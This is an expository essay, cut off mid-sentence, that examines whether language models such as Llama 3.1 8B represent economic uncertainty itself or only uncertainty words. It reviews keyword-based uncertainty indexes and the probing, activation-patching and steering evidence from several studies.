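# Do language models represent economic uncertainty itself, or only the words for it?

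## What economic uncertainty is and what it means for a model to represent it

A language model is a program that learns to predict how a text continues. Suppose that one reads these two sentences:

- The company's outlook for next year is uncertain.
- Maria stakes $1,000 on a single toss of a fair coin.

Both outcomes are uncertain. The sentence about the company contains a word for this uncertainty, but the one about Maria doesn't, so a reader has to infer it from the facts. Does the same thing happen inside the model in both cases?

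The question matters in practice because analysts already use language models to sort company statements by how uncertain they are. A model could do this by working out how open each outcome is. It could also do fairly well by responding to words like "unclear" and "volatile", but it would then misjudge a statement that describes a gamble without using such words. Wang, Pérez and colleagues argue in *Localization and Steering of Economic Uncertainty in Large Language Models* that people can reliably audit and steer a model that has a coherent internal feature for uncertainty, but not one that only matches surface words.

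Uncertainty words are words that express uncertainty directly, such as "uncertain", "may" or "volatile". Situational uncertainty follows from the facts in a text, such as Maria's bet or a pending court ruling, whether or not the text contains an uncertainty word.

### Spread and expected value

Economic uncertainty is how widely future economic outcomes could spread around their expected value. The expected value is an average that weights each outcome by its probability. If outcome *x* with index *i* has probability *p* with the same index, then

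$$\mu=\sum_i p_i x_i, \qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\sum_i p_i\,(x_i-\mu)^2}$$

where *μ* is the expected value and *σ*, the standard deviation, is a common measure of spread. Maria gains or loses $1,000 with equal probability, so *μ* is zero and *σ* is $1,000. With a stake of $10, *μ* would still be zero and *σ* would be $10.

Wang and colleagues use tariffs to illustrate the difference between bad news and uncertainty. A company that expects a 10% fall in sales is giving bad news with little uncertainty. A company that expects a fall of anywhere from 5% to 30% is giving bad news with a lot of uncertainty. If every value in that range is equally likely, the expected fall is 17.5%, with a standard deviation of about 7.2 percentage points, so the more uncertain forecast is also the worse one. An internal pattern that separates "10%" from "5% to 30%" could therefore represent either the expected fall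 or the uncertainty. A range from 0% to 20% would keep the expected fall at 10% and change only the spread, which economists call a mean-preserving spread.

Under this definition, uncertainty can be high even when no loss is possible, as with a free lottery ticket that pays either $1,000 or nothing. In the economy, though, high uncertainty usually coincides with bad news. *Fluctuations in Uncertainty* (Bloom, 2013) reviews 17 uncertainty shocks between 1962 and 2008, each a jump in stock-market volatility. All but one, including the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September, lowered expected growth. The exception, a turn in the business cycle in October 1982, was minor. *What Is Certain about Uncertainty?* (Cascaldi-Garcia, Sarisoy and colleagues, 2023) also associates heightened uncertainty with negative real and financial outcomes.

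The word "uncertainty" also becomes more common during recessions. Bloom cites a count in which it appears 52% more often in the Beige Book, the Federal Reserve's regular overview of the US economy. Such text gives a model comparatively few examples that separate uncertainty from bad news, so researchers could easily mistake an internal pattern that represents danger or loss for one that represents uncertainty.

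### Risk attitude and the model's own doubt

Risk attitude is how much an agent likes or dislikes a spread of outcomes, as distinct from how large it takes the spread to be. Economists describe it with the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the agent values exactly as much as the gamble. For a risk-averse agent, Ilut and Schneider (2022), in *Modeling Uncertainty as Ambiguity*, give the condition

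$$v(CE)=E[v(c)]$$

where *c* is the uncertain payoff, *E* is the expected value and *v* is a function that rises ever more slowly as *c* grows. Suppose that Maria owns $10,000 and that *v* is the logarithm. The toss leaves her with $11,000 or $9,000, and her certainty equivalent is the square root of their product, about $9,950. She would pay roughly $50 to get out of the bet. Someone with a straight-line *v* would pay nothing, and a keen gambler would pay to stay in. The spread is the same for all of them.

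*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) makes this distinction for language models. The study fitted curves linking perceived risk to choice for six models on three tasks. More perceived risk went with more cautious choices throughout, but some models were more cautious than others at the same level of perceived risk. With one model left out, the ranking by caution was identical on all three tasks. This complicates any experiment that measures only choices, because an intervention that makes a model buy fewer shares may have raised either its estimate of the spread or its aversion to spread.

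The model's own doubt, meaning how unsure it is of its answer, is also distinct from economic uncertainty. *The Value Axis* (2026) notes that the basic measures of this doubt come from the probabilities the model assigns to the next token (a word or part of a word). Doubt is high when no candidate gets much probability, or when the entropy is high, meaning that the probability is spread over many candidates. A model can be almost certain of a coin's chance of landing heads but very unsure of a small town's population in 1950, which is a settled fact. The model's doubt does sometimes coincide with uncertainty in the world. If a text breaks off after "the coin came up", for example, a good prediction of the next word has to split the probability between "heads" and "tails".

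Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022), in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, point out that uncertainty, unlike most things that a brain represents, is a property of an observer's beliefs and not of the world. A text about a merger can therefore involve the manager's uncertainty, the reader's and the model's. Situational uncertainty is the uncertainty of a reader who knows only the facts in the text.

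### Risk and ambiguity

Maria knows her odds, but a company waiting for a court ruling usually doesn't. Uncertainty with known probabilities is called risk, and uncertainty with unknown probabilities is called ambiguity. Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921, though he used the word "uncertainty" only for the unknown kind. Bloom's example of ambiguity is the number of items in his own wallet, to which a reader can hardly assign sensible probabilities.

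A thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg shows that the distinction can change what people choose. In Ilut and Schneider's version, one event has a known probability of one half, and people know nothing about another event. A winning bet pays one dollar. It seems reasonable to prefer betting on the known event to betting on the unknown one, and just as reasonable to prefer betting against the known event to betting against the unknown one. But no single probability *q* for the unknown event fits both preferences, because the first requires *q* to be below one half and the second requires it to be above one half.

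Economists avoid the contradiction by giving the agent a set of probabilities. In a widely used model, the agent values each bet using the least favourable probability in the set. If the set runs from 0.4 to 0.6, a bet for or against the unknown event is worth 40 cents, while a bet for or against the known event is worth 50.

Defining uncertainty as spread works less well for ambiguity, because a set of possible probabilities can imply a set of expected values. An ambiguity-averse agent acts on the lowest of these, so more ambiguity can affect its choices in the same way as worse news. Bloom uses "uncertainty" for both risk and ambiguity, and the definition that Wang and colleagues use does not distinguish known odds from unknown ones. A language model might still represent the two separately. For example, a pattern that responds to coin tosses, where the odds are known, might not respond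 to lawsuits, where they are not.

### Reading and changing internal states

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in:

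$$h^{(\ell)}=h^{(\ell-1)}+\Delta h^{(\ell)}$$

Components called attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's, so the vector at the full stop may hold a summary of the whole sentence. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a paper on models' own uncertainty, starts from the fact that components can pass information to each other only through the residual stream. Any information about a bet or a forecast must therefore reach later layers through that stream.

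A direction is a line in the space of these vectors along which a property is thought to vary. The simplest recipe takes *N* pairs of texts, one text of each pair with high uncertainty and one with low, and averages the differences between their vectors:

$$d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{high}}-h_i^{\text{low}}\right)$$

A new text's uncertainty score is then the position of its vector along *d*. Wang and colleagues apply this method to the open model Llama 3.1 8B, with *d* rescaled to length one. The average reflects every systematic difference between the two groups of texts, so if the high-uncertainty texts are also gloomier, *d* is partly a direction for gloom.

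A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a property from the vectors by giving each number in them a weight. When a probe succeeds on texts outside its training set, the vectors contain the information in an easily readable form. However, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can also score well by memorising which words go with which label. Researchers guard against this with control tasks, which assign random labels to words to measure how well a probe can score by memorisation alone.

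Activation patching changes a model's internal activations while it runs. A researcher runs the model on a high-uncertainty text and saves the vector at one layer and one token, then runs it on a low-uncertainty text and swaps in the saved vector. If the model's answer changes from "low" to "high", the answer depends on something in that vector. Because the swap also carries over tone and topic, patching is better for locating information than for identifying it.

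Steering is narrower. It adds a multiple of one direction to the stream,

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha d$$

and the researcher watches how the output changes as *α* grows or turns negative. A large *α* can simply garble the output. A convincing result therefore needs opposite effects from opposite signs, at strengths where the answers still make sense.

### Three requirements

To represent economic uncertainty as a concept, a model needs an internal state that carries information about the spread of outcomes regardless of wording, and it must use that state.

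Neuroscience has its own version of the wording requirement, which Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) explain with apples in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. Suppose that a brain signal rises when a person looks at a ripe apple. If all the ripe apples in the experiment are red and all the unripe ones green, the signal may reflect colour rather than ripeness. Adding a variety that can be green when ripe helps to separate the two. For a language model, ripeness corresponds to the spread of possible outcomes and colour to vocabulary. The equivalent of a ripe green apple is a coin toss for money described without uncertainty words, and the equivalent of an unripe red one is a text full of "may" and "volatile" about an outcome that is already fixed.

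Pohl and colleagues state the test with mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let *s* be the spread, *n* the wording and *r* the internal state. Then

$$\text{conditional sensitivity}=\frac{I(s;r\mid n)}{H(s\mid n)}, \qquad \text{invariance}=1-\frac{I(n;r\mid s)}{H(r\mid s)}$$

where *H* is entropy and the vertical bar means "given". Conditional sensitivity is high if *r* still distinguishes a wide spread from a narrow one among texts with the same wording. Invariance is high if, among texts with the same spread, the wording makes no further difference to *r*. A whole residual-stream vector would fail on invariance, since a model needs the exact words to predict the next one. The sensible candidate for *r* is the position along a single direction.

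Walker and colleagues apply these criteria to uncertainty in the brain. Experimenters can make people unsure about the tilt of a striped pattern by lowering its contrast. A brain signal that changes with contrast might represent contrast alone, so it counts as a signal for uncertainty only if it tracks uncertainty when contrast is fixed. They also list expected reward as a confounding variable, which is similar to the problem of good and bad news in economic text.

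What looks like a representation of a concept in a language model may partly reflect wording. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the influence of exact wording may persist in the middle layers even as the words become harder for a probe to read, so a pattern's depth in the model doesn't show that it is abstract. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to identify which capabilities a user's request calls for, then tested them on 220 requests with misleading surface words. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe got 94% of answers fully correct on the ordinary test and 60% on the misleading one. A classifier that only counts words fell from 83% to 39%. The probe evidently detected more than vocabulary, but the size of its drop suggests that it relied partly on vocabulary.

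Research on emotions is a more encouraging precedent. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) extracted directions for 171 emotions from stories written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The directions also activated on scenarios that evoke an emotion without naming it. Changing only the dose in a sentence about taking Tylenol for back pain, from safe to dangerous, changed their activation. A test for economic uncertainty could similarly change only the size of the stake in a coin toss. Steering with the "blissful" direction also raised the model's preference for activities, while steering with the "hostile" direction lowered it.

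That last step concerns whether the model uses the information, which is easy to assume. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish between information that is present in a system, information in a usable format and information the system actually uses. They observe that machine-learning researchers commonly say "representation" when they mean only that information is present. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a direction in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, that separates gains and losses on paper from those already realized, a difference that affects how much risk people take. They derived the direction from 756 matched pairs of prompts, and it also worked on new prompts. But steering the model along it left the median wager unchanged at every strength, and steering the opposite way did not reverse the small shifts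 in the average. The result shows that finding a readable direction is weak evidence that the model uses it, although the study covers one layer of one small model, which may hold the same information in another form that does affect its bets.

Whether a model uses an internal state may also depend on the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal to tie each claim about what a model represents to a particular task, and objects that such claims are less general and explain less. For example, a model could use one internal state to label statements as uncertain but ignore it when dividing money between shares and bonds. Under Harding's proposal, that state would represent uncertainty for the labelling task, but a model with a fuller concept of uncertainty ought to use it in both tasks.

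### The rival answers

If the model has a shared representation, the same internal pattern responds to both the word "uncertain" and Maria's bet, and the model uses it in both cases. Wang and colleagues use their Llama experiment to argue for a single, universal representation.

A word-bound representation responds to uncertainty words but not to uncertain situations described without them. It could cover hundreds of phrases, such as "remains to be seen", and pass every test on new sentences that use those phrases. It would still not respond to Maria's bet, an uncertain situation described without such phrases.

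The model might instead represent uncertainty words and uncertain situations separately. Pohl and colleagues describe a parallel in the brain, where the visual and auditory systems may each represent the same feature independently. A signal that tracks the feature only in sight therefore does not prove that the brain fails to represent it in sound. Similarly, if a direction found from uncertainty words fails on gambles, the model may still represent the uncertainty of gambles in another way, and a researcher has to use gambles to look for it.

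The remaining possibility is that the shared pattern tracks danger or bad news. Such a pattern would respond to both of the opening sentences, because Maria may lose $1,000 and "volatile" often appears alongside bad news in financial text. It could also make a steered model more cautious with money. Experiments in which every uncertain text contains a possible loss cannot distinguish this pattern from one for spread. The free lottery ticket, which is uncertain but carries no possible loss, and a certain loss of $1,000 are therefore more informative cases than a hundred more forecasts of possible losses.

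More than one of these answers can be true of the same model. A model might have a pattern tied to specific words in its early layers and a shared pattern in later ones. Or it might use the same pattern for uncertainty words and coin tosses, but not for lawsuits, where nobody knows the odds.

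## Uncertainty measured by counting words

Economists were measuring uncertainty in text, mostly by counting words, long before language models became good at reading. A word count depends only on vocabulary, so a result that a word count could also produce is not evidence that a language model represents uncertainty itself.

### The Economic Policy Uncertainty index

Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, built the best-known count from ten leading US newspapers. An article counts if it contains at least one term from each of three groups:

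- economy: "economic" or "economy"
- uncertainty: "uncertain" or "uncertainty"
- policy: "Congress", "deficit", "Federal Reserve", "legislation", "regulation" or "White House"

Close variants such as "regulatory" also count. Because some newspapers print far more articles than others, the index uses shares:

$$Z_t=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{X_{it}}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \text{EPU}_t=100\times\frac{Z_t}{\bar Z}$$

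where *X* is the share of newspaper *i*'s articles in month *t* that meet the rule, *σ* is the standard deviation of that share over time, and the bar marks the average of *Z* from 1985 to 2009. Here *σ* describes how much a newspaper's word use varies from month to month. Nothing in the formula estimates how widely economic outcomes could spread. An article about slight uncertainty over a minor regulation adds as much as one about a possible default on the national debt.

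The index still follows events fairly well. It jumped after the attacks of 11 September and during the 2011 dispute over the debt ceiling. When Baker and colleagues replaced the policy terms with phrases such as "stock price", the count correlated at 0.73 with the VIX, a measure of the stock-market volatility that option prices imply for the next 30 days. So a method that ignores meaning can track the spread of outcomes, presumably because journalists write "uncertainty" more often when outcomes are more uncertain. A language model whose scores track market volatility might be doing no more than counting such words.

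However, the count depends on which words journalists choose. The index shows no large spike for the partial government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996, and fewer than 2% of the more than 8,000 articles about them mentioned uncertainty. Baker and colleagues conclude that political turmoil does not necessarily raise uncertainty by their measure. But reporters may also have described an undecided outcome without using the word "uncertainty", and the index does not show which explanation is correct.

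To check the rule against human judgment, teams of University of Chicago students read 12,009 articles and recorded whether each one discussed uncertainty about economic policy. The quarterly index based on their labels had a correlation of 0.86 with the keyword-based index. That correlation overstates how well the keywords match the students' judgments, because both indexes include, as a common factor, how often the newspapers as a whole mention the economy and uncertainty in the same article.

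The students also read only articles that contained both an economy term and an uncertainty term. This was sensible, since just 0.5% of all articles contain both and the main purpose was to choose the policy terms. But it means the audit cannot show how much uncertainty journalists describe without using the words "uncertain" and "uncertainty".

### Misses and false matches

Counting words misses some descriptions of uncertainty. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty* (Keith, O'Connor and colleagues, 2020) points out that the rule misses a sentence beginning "It remains unclear whether the government will implement new incentives". A longer word list would catch that sentence, but not the paper's example from the *New York Times* of a man who "shakes his head in bewilderment" when asked whether the Mexican stock market will rise or plunge tomorrow. A reader has to infer his uncertainty from the gesture.

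Longer lists have a drawback too, because they can include words that are closer to bad news than to uncertainty. When Keith and colleagues extended the uncertainty terms with words that tend to occur in similar contexts, they added "unclear" and "unsure", but also "turmoil" and "worries".

In *Firm-Level Political Risk*, Hassan, Hollander and colleagues (2019) applied word counting to earnings calls, the quarterly conferences in which managers discuss results with analysts. They compared political texts with non-political ones to find two-word phrases typical of political texts, such as "public opinion". They then counted how often these phrases occurred together with synonyms for "risk" or "uncertainty" in each of 178,173 calls, and divided the count by the call's length. A simpler version measures overall risk by counting the synonyms alone.

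Hassan and colleagues also tried to separate uncertainty from bad news by building a parallel measure of sentiment, which counts the political phrases that occur with positive or negative words. Firms with higher measured political risk had more volatile shares and invested and hired less, even after controlling for sentiment. A language model's score can therefore pass a similar control even if it reflects nothing more abstract than vocabulary.

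Wang and colleagues reproduce a list of 40 synonyms from a later study by Hassan's group. It includes plain uncertainty words ("unclear", "unpredictable"), words for danger ("threat", "fear") and words from betting and speculation ("bet", "chance", "prospect", "venture"). "Maria places a bet of $1,000" therefore contains a listed word, while "Maria stakes $1,000 on a single toss of a fair coin" describes a gamble without using one. If an internal pattern responds to both "unclear" and the sentence with "bet", it may be responding only to this kind of vocabulary. A gamble tests for situational uncertainty only if its description avoids such words.

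A word list can be right by accident. In an earnings call, the management of the chipmaker TSMC was asked whether demand for AI is real. It admitted to being very nervous about it and added "You bet", because the company had to invest between $52 billion and $56 billion. "You bet" here means "of course", yet it is the only match with the list in an excerpt that Wang and colleagues label as highly uncertain. The list cannot detect the actual source of uncertainty, which is a huge investment whose return depends on future demand.

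Counting words gets other cases clearly wrong. Wang and colleagues label an excerpt from the freelance platform Upwork as low in uncertainty, but it contains "There's no doubt that AI is reshaping how work gets done", and "doubt" is on the list. Counting also misses the uncertainty in "Sales will fall by 5% to 30%", which gives a wide range of outcomes but contains no listed word. A classifier that used only counts of the listed words got 56% of Wang and colleagues' more natural synthetic statements right, barely better than guessing.

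### Language models against the keyword rule

*Narratives to Numbers* (Hartley, 2025) measured how much language models improve on the keyword rule behind the Economic Policy Uncertainty index. It used the 10,393 audited articles that remained after duplicates and articles without usable text were removed. Hartley fine-tuned three models, BERT (a compact older model), Longformer (a small model built for long documents) and Llama 3.1 8B, by training them further to predict the auditors' labels. Hartley used 70% of the articles for this training, 20% to choose settings and the remaining 1,040 for the final test.

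The keyword rule found 45% of the articles that auditors had marked as being about policy uncertainty. Longformer, reading up to 2,048 tokens of each article, found 82%. Across all test articles, Longformer agreed with the auditors on 76.2% and Llama on 78.4%, compared with about 60% for the keyword rule, so the improvement did not come from flagging everything. On F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of relevant articles found with the share of flagged articles that are relevant, the models scored 46% higher than the rule.

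If anything, the comparison favours the keywords, because Baker and colleagues had used this same audit to choose them, as Hartley points out in the November 2025 version of the paper. The models may also be close to the best performance the labels allow, since Keith and colleagues calculated that two auditors reading the same article agreed only 80% of the time.

The index built from the models' labels also improves. In a separate test, Hartley held the years 2006 to 2012 out of training. For those years, the Longformer index had a correlation of 0.70 with the auditors' index, compared with 0.24 for the keyword index. Hartley built all of these series from the audited articles alone, which probably helps explain why the keyword figure is so far below the 0.86 that Baker and colleagues reported.

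Because of how Baker and colleagues chose the articles, nearly every article in the test contains "uncertain" or "uncertainty", so the keyword rule's misses must come mostly from its short list of policy terms. An article about uncertainty over "taxes" or "the Senate" fails the rule if it contains none of the listed terms. A model can find such articles by being better at recognising policy, so the gain can't show that the models recognise uncertainty without the words for it.

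More than half of the improvement over the keyword rule can be achieved without a language model. Hartley also trained a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, on the counts of single words in each article, so it ignored word order but could learn its own word list. It performed about as well as the language models did when they read only the first 128 tokens, which corresponds to an F1 score of roughly 68. The keyword rule's score works out to about 53 and the best models' to about 77.

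Hartley offers some evidence that the models learned the concept. Longformer was wrong on 37% of the articles about which auditors felt unsure and on only 18% of those about which they felt certain, whereas the keyword rule's error rate hardly varied. We would expect this pattern from a model that had learned the auditors' concept of policy uncertainty. But articles that are clear to a human probably also contain more telltale words, so a classifier that adds up evidence from many words could show the same pattern. Hartley does not look inside the models to find out which explanation is right.

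Fine-tuning complicates the question further because it changes the model's internal states. Hartley also froze the pre-trained model and trained only a simple logistic classifier on its output vector, which is much like fitting a probe. Compared with the fine-tuned version, Longformer's F1 score fell from 76.7 to 62.5 with full-length input, but only from 68.2 to 67.2 with 128 tokens. The frozen model evidently holds usable information about short passages but does not summarise long articles in a form that suits this task. How well the fine-tuned version performs is therefore a poor guide to what the original model represented. Hartley reports this comparison for BERT and Longformer, but not for Llama.

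A larger application comes closer to testing whether a model can detect uncertainty without the words for it. Hartley ran Longformer on about 360 million articles from *American Stories*, an archive of digitised historical newspapers, without first selecting for uncertainty words. The model flagged between 1% and 3% of the articles, depending on the threshold, and the keyword rule flagged 0.003%. Scanning errors account for part of the gap, because a misspelt "uncertainty" doesn't match the rule. Nobody has labelled these articles by hand, so it is unclear how many describe uncertainty. Nearly all the training articles contained the word, so the model may have learned only to recognise news about economic policy, whether or not it describes uncertainty.

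Between 1900 and 1950, stock returns tended to be lower in months when the keyword index rose, with a coefficient of −0.033. For the Longformer index, the coefficient was −0.004, too small to distinguish from zero. More than 80% of the articles it flagged were neutral in tone. When Hartley kept only the negative ones, the coefficient was −0.029 at the most inclusive threshold. Hartley attributes the difference to the keywords picking up alarm along with uncertainty, whereas the model also includes matter-of-fact reporting.

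That would be an advantage over the word list, since a measure of spread should not depend on tone. But the evidence is weak, because the two indices draw on different newspaper archives. The effect in negative articles also disappeared when Hartley raised the threshold for flagging an article, a change that removed much of the coverage of war and foreign affairs.

### Changing a single hedge

A more direct approach is to change one uncertainty word and watch the model's internal vectors. Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh (2025), in *Mapping Clinical Doubt*, describe their study as a comparison of medical statements such as "is consistent with" and "may be consistent with". They measure the shift at layer *ℓ* as

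$$\text{MSU}^{(\ell)}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|h_i^{(\ell,\text{certain})}-h_i^{(\ell,\text{uncertain})}\right\|_2$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector and MSU for "Model Sensitivity to Uncertainty". In Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers, the value rose from 2.67 in the first layer to 31.96 in the last. Two small Qwen models also showed larger shifts in later layers. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that models treat linguistic uncertainty as a high-level feature of meaning that emerges gradually.

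The experiment supports much less than that. Its 3,114 pairs come from a collection of general policy claims, not from medical text. Each prompt replaces the verb in a claim such as "Governments and technology companies must do more to protect online privacy" with a blank and offers two options, "A) Must" and "B) Might". The two prompts in a pair are identical except for the final token, which is the letter A in one and B in the other. Sridhar and colleagues read the vectors at that token, so the shift may reflect the difference between two letters.

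The formula makes this hard to rule out. It resembles the calculation of a direction, but it takes the length of each difference before averaging. Differences that point in unrelated directions therefore all add to the score, although they would largely cancel if the vectors themselves were averaged. Changing any token shifts the vectors somewhat, and residual-stream vectors usually grow longer with depth, so a rising curve is not specific to uncertainty. Options that differ in something else, such as "red" and "blue", would have given a baseline. Sridhar and colleagues also plot the vectors and find separate clusters for certain and uncertain prompts, but in the examples they give, the certain option is always A.

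The verbs also differ in more than certainty. In a policy claim, "must" expresses an obligation, so replacing it with "might" turns a demand into a guess about what governments will do.

Even the medical comparison would not answer the main question. Changing "is consistent with a heart attack" to "may be consistent with a heart attack" adds a hedge and also makes the diagnosis less certain, so a word-bound representation and a shared one would both respond. A word-bound representation would not respond to "The blood test that will settle the diagnosis comes back tomorrow", which leaves the diagnosis open without a hedge.

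## A direction for economic uncertainty in Llama 3.1 8B

Wang and colleagues compare whole statements instead of single hedges. Each pair of statements covers the same economic topic, but one statement describes an open outcome and the other a settled one. They look for a direction in the residual stream that separates the two kinds of statement, then add it to the model's vectors to see whether doing so changes how the model labels statements and invests money. They conclude that the model relies on a single, universal representation of uncertainty.

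Llama 3.1 8B has a direction that works across varied wording and changes the model's behaviour. It is much less clear that this direction represents the spread of possible outcomes, because a direction for the answer "HIGH", for bad news or for caution could produce most of the same results.

### Two sets of statements

Each set contains 200 pairs. Wang and colleagues used 100 of them to find the direction and kept the other 100 for testing.

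A program assembled the first set from 20 topics, nine sentence frames and ten endings, five for each level of uncertainty. GDP growth, for example, "is being assessed against dozens of moving pieces" in a high-uncertainty statement and "has been hard-coded into the implementation phase" in a low-uncertainty one.

Some of these parts put uncertain-sounding phrases into low-uncertainty statements. One frame begins "Despite the talk of 'moving pieces'", another mentions analysts who monitor a "chaotic interplay" of variables, and one low-uncertainty ending calls recent market volatility irrelevant. If the program chose its parts evenly, about 38% of the low-uncertainty statements contain such a phrase. A method that treats every "chaotic" or "volatility" as a sign of uncertainty would misclassify these statements. However, the low-uncertainty endings also contain words that express strong certainty,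 such as "immutable", "locked" and "deterministic", and a method could rely on those instead.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the second set in the style of earnings calls. Wang and colleagues gave it a definition of economic uncertainty, told it that uncertainty is not sentiment and showed it pairs of real excerpts. They asked it to express uncertainty in varied ways, including wide numerical ranges, conditional forecasts, conflicting signals, open-ended timelines and hedges such as "could" and "may". In one high-uncertainty statement, managers have "stopped trying to call the exact quarter of recovery" in the memory-chip market and are planning for a range from the third quarter to the first quarter of next year. In the low-uncertainty counterpart, managers say the inventory problem is over in two segments and expect revenue to grow by 22%.

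That pair has a weakness, since the low-uncertainty statement is also much better news. Claude did see a real example that combined low uncertainty with bad news, in which the education company Chegg reports falling traffic and expects to miss its goals. But Wang and colleagues do not report whether the high-uncertainty statements were gloomier on average. If they were, the direction would partly reflect gloom.

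### Keywords and language models

When Wang and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 8B with a definition and four labelled examples, it labelled 99.5% of the templated statements and 98% of the Claude-written ones correctly. Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B made no mistakes. The baseline, a small neural network given only weighted counts of the 40 words on the list from Hassan's group, scored 69% on the templated statements and 56% on the Claude-written ones. Wang and colleagues take the gap as a sign that language models use context beyond keyword frequency.

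The templates explain the 69%. Two of the five high-uncertainty endings contain a listed word ("unknown" and "unpredictability"), and none of the low-uncertainty endings does. A classifier that recognised these two words and labelled every other statement low would get 40% of the high-uncertainty statements and all of the low-uncertainty ones right, or 70% overall. The baseline therefore probably failed because its word list is incomplete. A classifier that could learn its own vocabulary, like the support vector machine in Hartley's study, could separate the templated statements perfectly by learning one distinctive word from each ending. Wang and colleagues do not report how such a classifier does on the Claude-written statements, which would be a more informative comparison.

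They also estimated how much each word contributes to the answer, using a variant of integrated gradients, which moves each word in steps from a neutral stand-in to its real value and adds up the effect on the output. Of the 100 most influential words, only "pending" and "unpredictable" are on the Hassan list. The other 98 include "hinge", "path", "copper" and "meteorologists". The word pairs that point towards high uncertainty include "error bars" and "materializing unevenly".

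The model evidently responds to words that aren't on the list. But "error bars" is still a surface clue, and a word like "copper" probably reflects the topic of a few statements. Wang and colleagues ran this analysis on Llama 3.3 70B, whereas all their work on internal vectors uses the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

### The full stop in layer 12

Wang and colleagues used activation patching to find where the model holds the relevant information. Their prompt defines economic uncertainty and asks for exactly one word, HIGH or LOW. It then gives two labelled examples for the templated set or four for the Claude-written set, followed by the test statement and "Label:".

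For each pair, they swapped vectors from the high-uncertainty statement into the run on the low-uncertainty one, one vector at a time. They did this in all 32 layers, for the last 20 tokens of the statement and the rest of the prompt. After each swap at layer *ℓ* and position *p*, they measured

$$\Delta_{\ell,p}=P(\text{HIGH})-P(\text{LOW})$$

which lies between −1 and 1. A value near 1 means that a single vector was enough to turn the answer from LOW into a confident HIGH.

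In both sets, swapping the vector at a token within the statement had the strongest effect at the final full stop, at layer 12. From about layer 12 onwards, swapping the vector at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, changed the answer almost completely. Wang and colleagues infer that the information travels directly from the full stop to the last token.

In the templated statements, several tokens before the full stop also had an effect in the early layers, while none of the 20 preceding tokens did in the Claude-written statements. Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that single words matter more in the templated set. Words may still matter in the Claude-written set, because if the clues are spread over a whole sentence, swapping one token leaves the others in place and the answer stays LOW.

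Models often summarise a sentence at its full stop. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found in *The Geometry of Truth* that older LLaMA-2 models store information about a statement's truth at the end of the statement, including its final punctuation. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that models summarise positive or negative tone at commas and full stops. The vector that Wang and colleagues swapped could therefore carry uncertainty, tone or several other properties of the statement.

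The direction could also encode the label the model is about to give. Wang and colleagues appear to read their vectors inside the labelling prompt, which asks for HIGH or LOW before the statement begins, so the model may already have worked out its answer by the time it reaches the statement's full stop. By contrast, when Marks and Tegmark visualised their models' vectors, they left out any prompt about truth so that the models would not be primed to consider it.

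### Two directions and four tests

Wang and colleagues then calculated a direction *d* for each set. They took the layer 12 vectors at the full stop, subtracted one vector from the other in each of the 100 training pairs, and averaged the differences.

The cosine between the two directions is 0.50, where 1 would mean they are identical and 0 that they are at right angles. Vectors in this model contain 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in such a large space nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so the overlap is not due to chance. But the directions are still 60 degrees apart. Only a quarter of the squared length of one lies along the other, and the rest comes from features specific to one set or from noise in the averages. The shared part could be uncertainty or anything else the two sets have in common, including the labels HIGH and LOW.

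To test the directions, Wang and colleagues classified the 200 held-out statements in each set by whether their position along *d* was above or below zero. They also trained a more flexible classifier, the mass-mean probe, on the same vectors.

| Trained on | Tested on | Zero threshold | Mass-mean probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templated | Templated | 100% | 100% |
| Claude-written | Claude-written | 100% | 100% |
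| Claude-written | Templated | 100% | 100% |
| Templated | Claude-written | 67% (high 100%, low 34%) | 95.5% (high 98%, low 93%) |

The templated direction scored 67% because it labelled every high-uncertainty statement correctly but also labelled 66 of the 100 low-uncertainty statements as high. As a group, the Claude-written statements seem to lie too far towards "high" for zero to be a sensible boundary.

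Nothing in the calculation guarantees that zero lies between the two classes. If *μ* with index H and *μ* with index L are the average vectors of the high- and low-uncertainty statements, the midpoint between them has the position

$$\frac{\mu_H+\mu_L}{2}\cdot d=\frac{\lVert\mu_H\rVert^2-\lVert\mu_L\rVert^2}{2\,\lVert\mu_H-\mu_L\rVert}$$

along their own direction. Zero is therefore the right boundary only when the two average vectors are about equally long, which was apparently close enough to true within each set. For statements from a different set, even this condition is not enough. Claude's statements differ from the templated ones in topic, length and style, and any of these differences could shift all of them along the templated direction.

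The mass-mean probe, which Marks and Tegmark introduced, deals with this in two ways. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, it assigns a vector *h* to the class *c* with the nearer average,

$$\hat y=\arg\min_{c}\;(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

where *Σ* describes how the vectors vary within each class. The inverse of *Σ* gives less weight to directions along which statements vary a lot for other reasons, such as topic. Multiplying out the two distances shows that the probe predicts HIGH when

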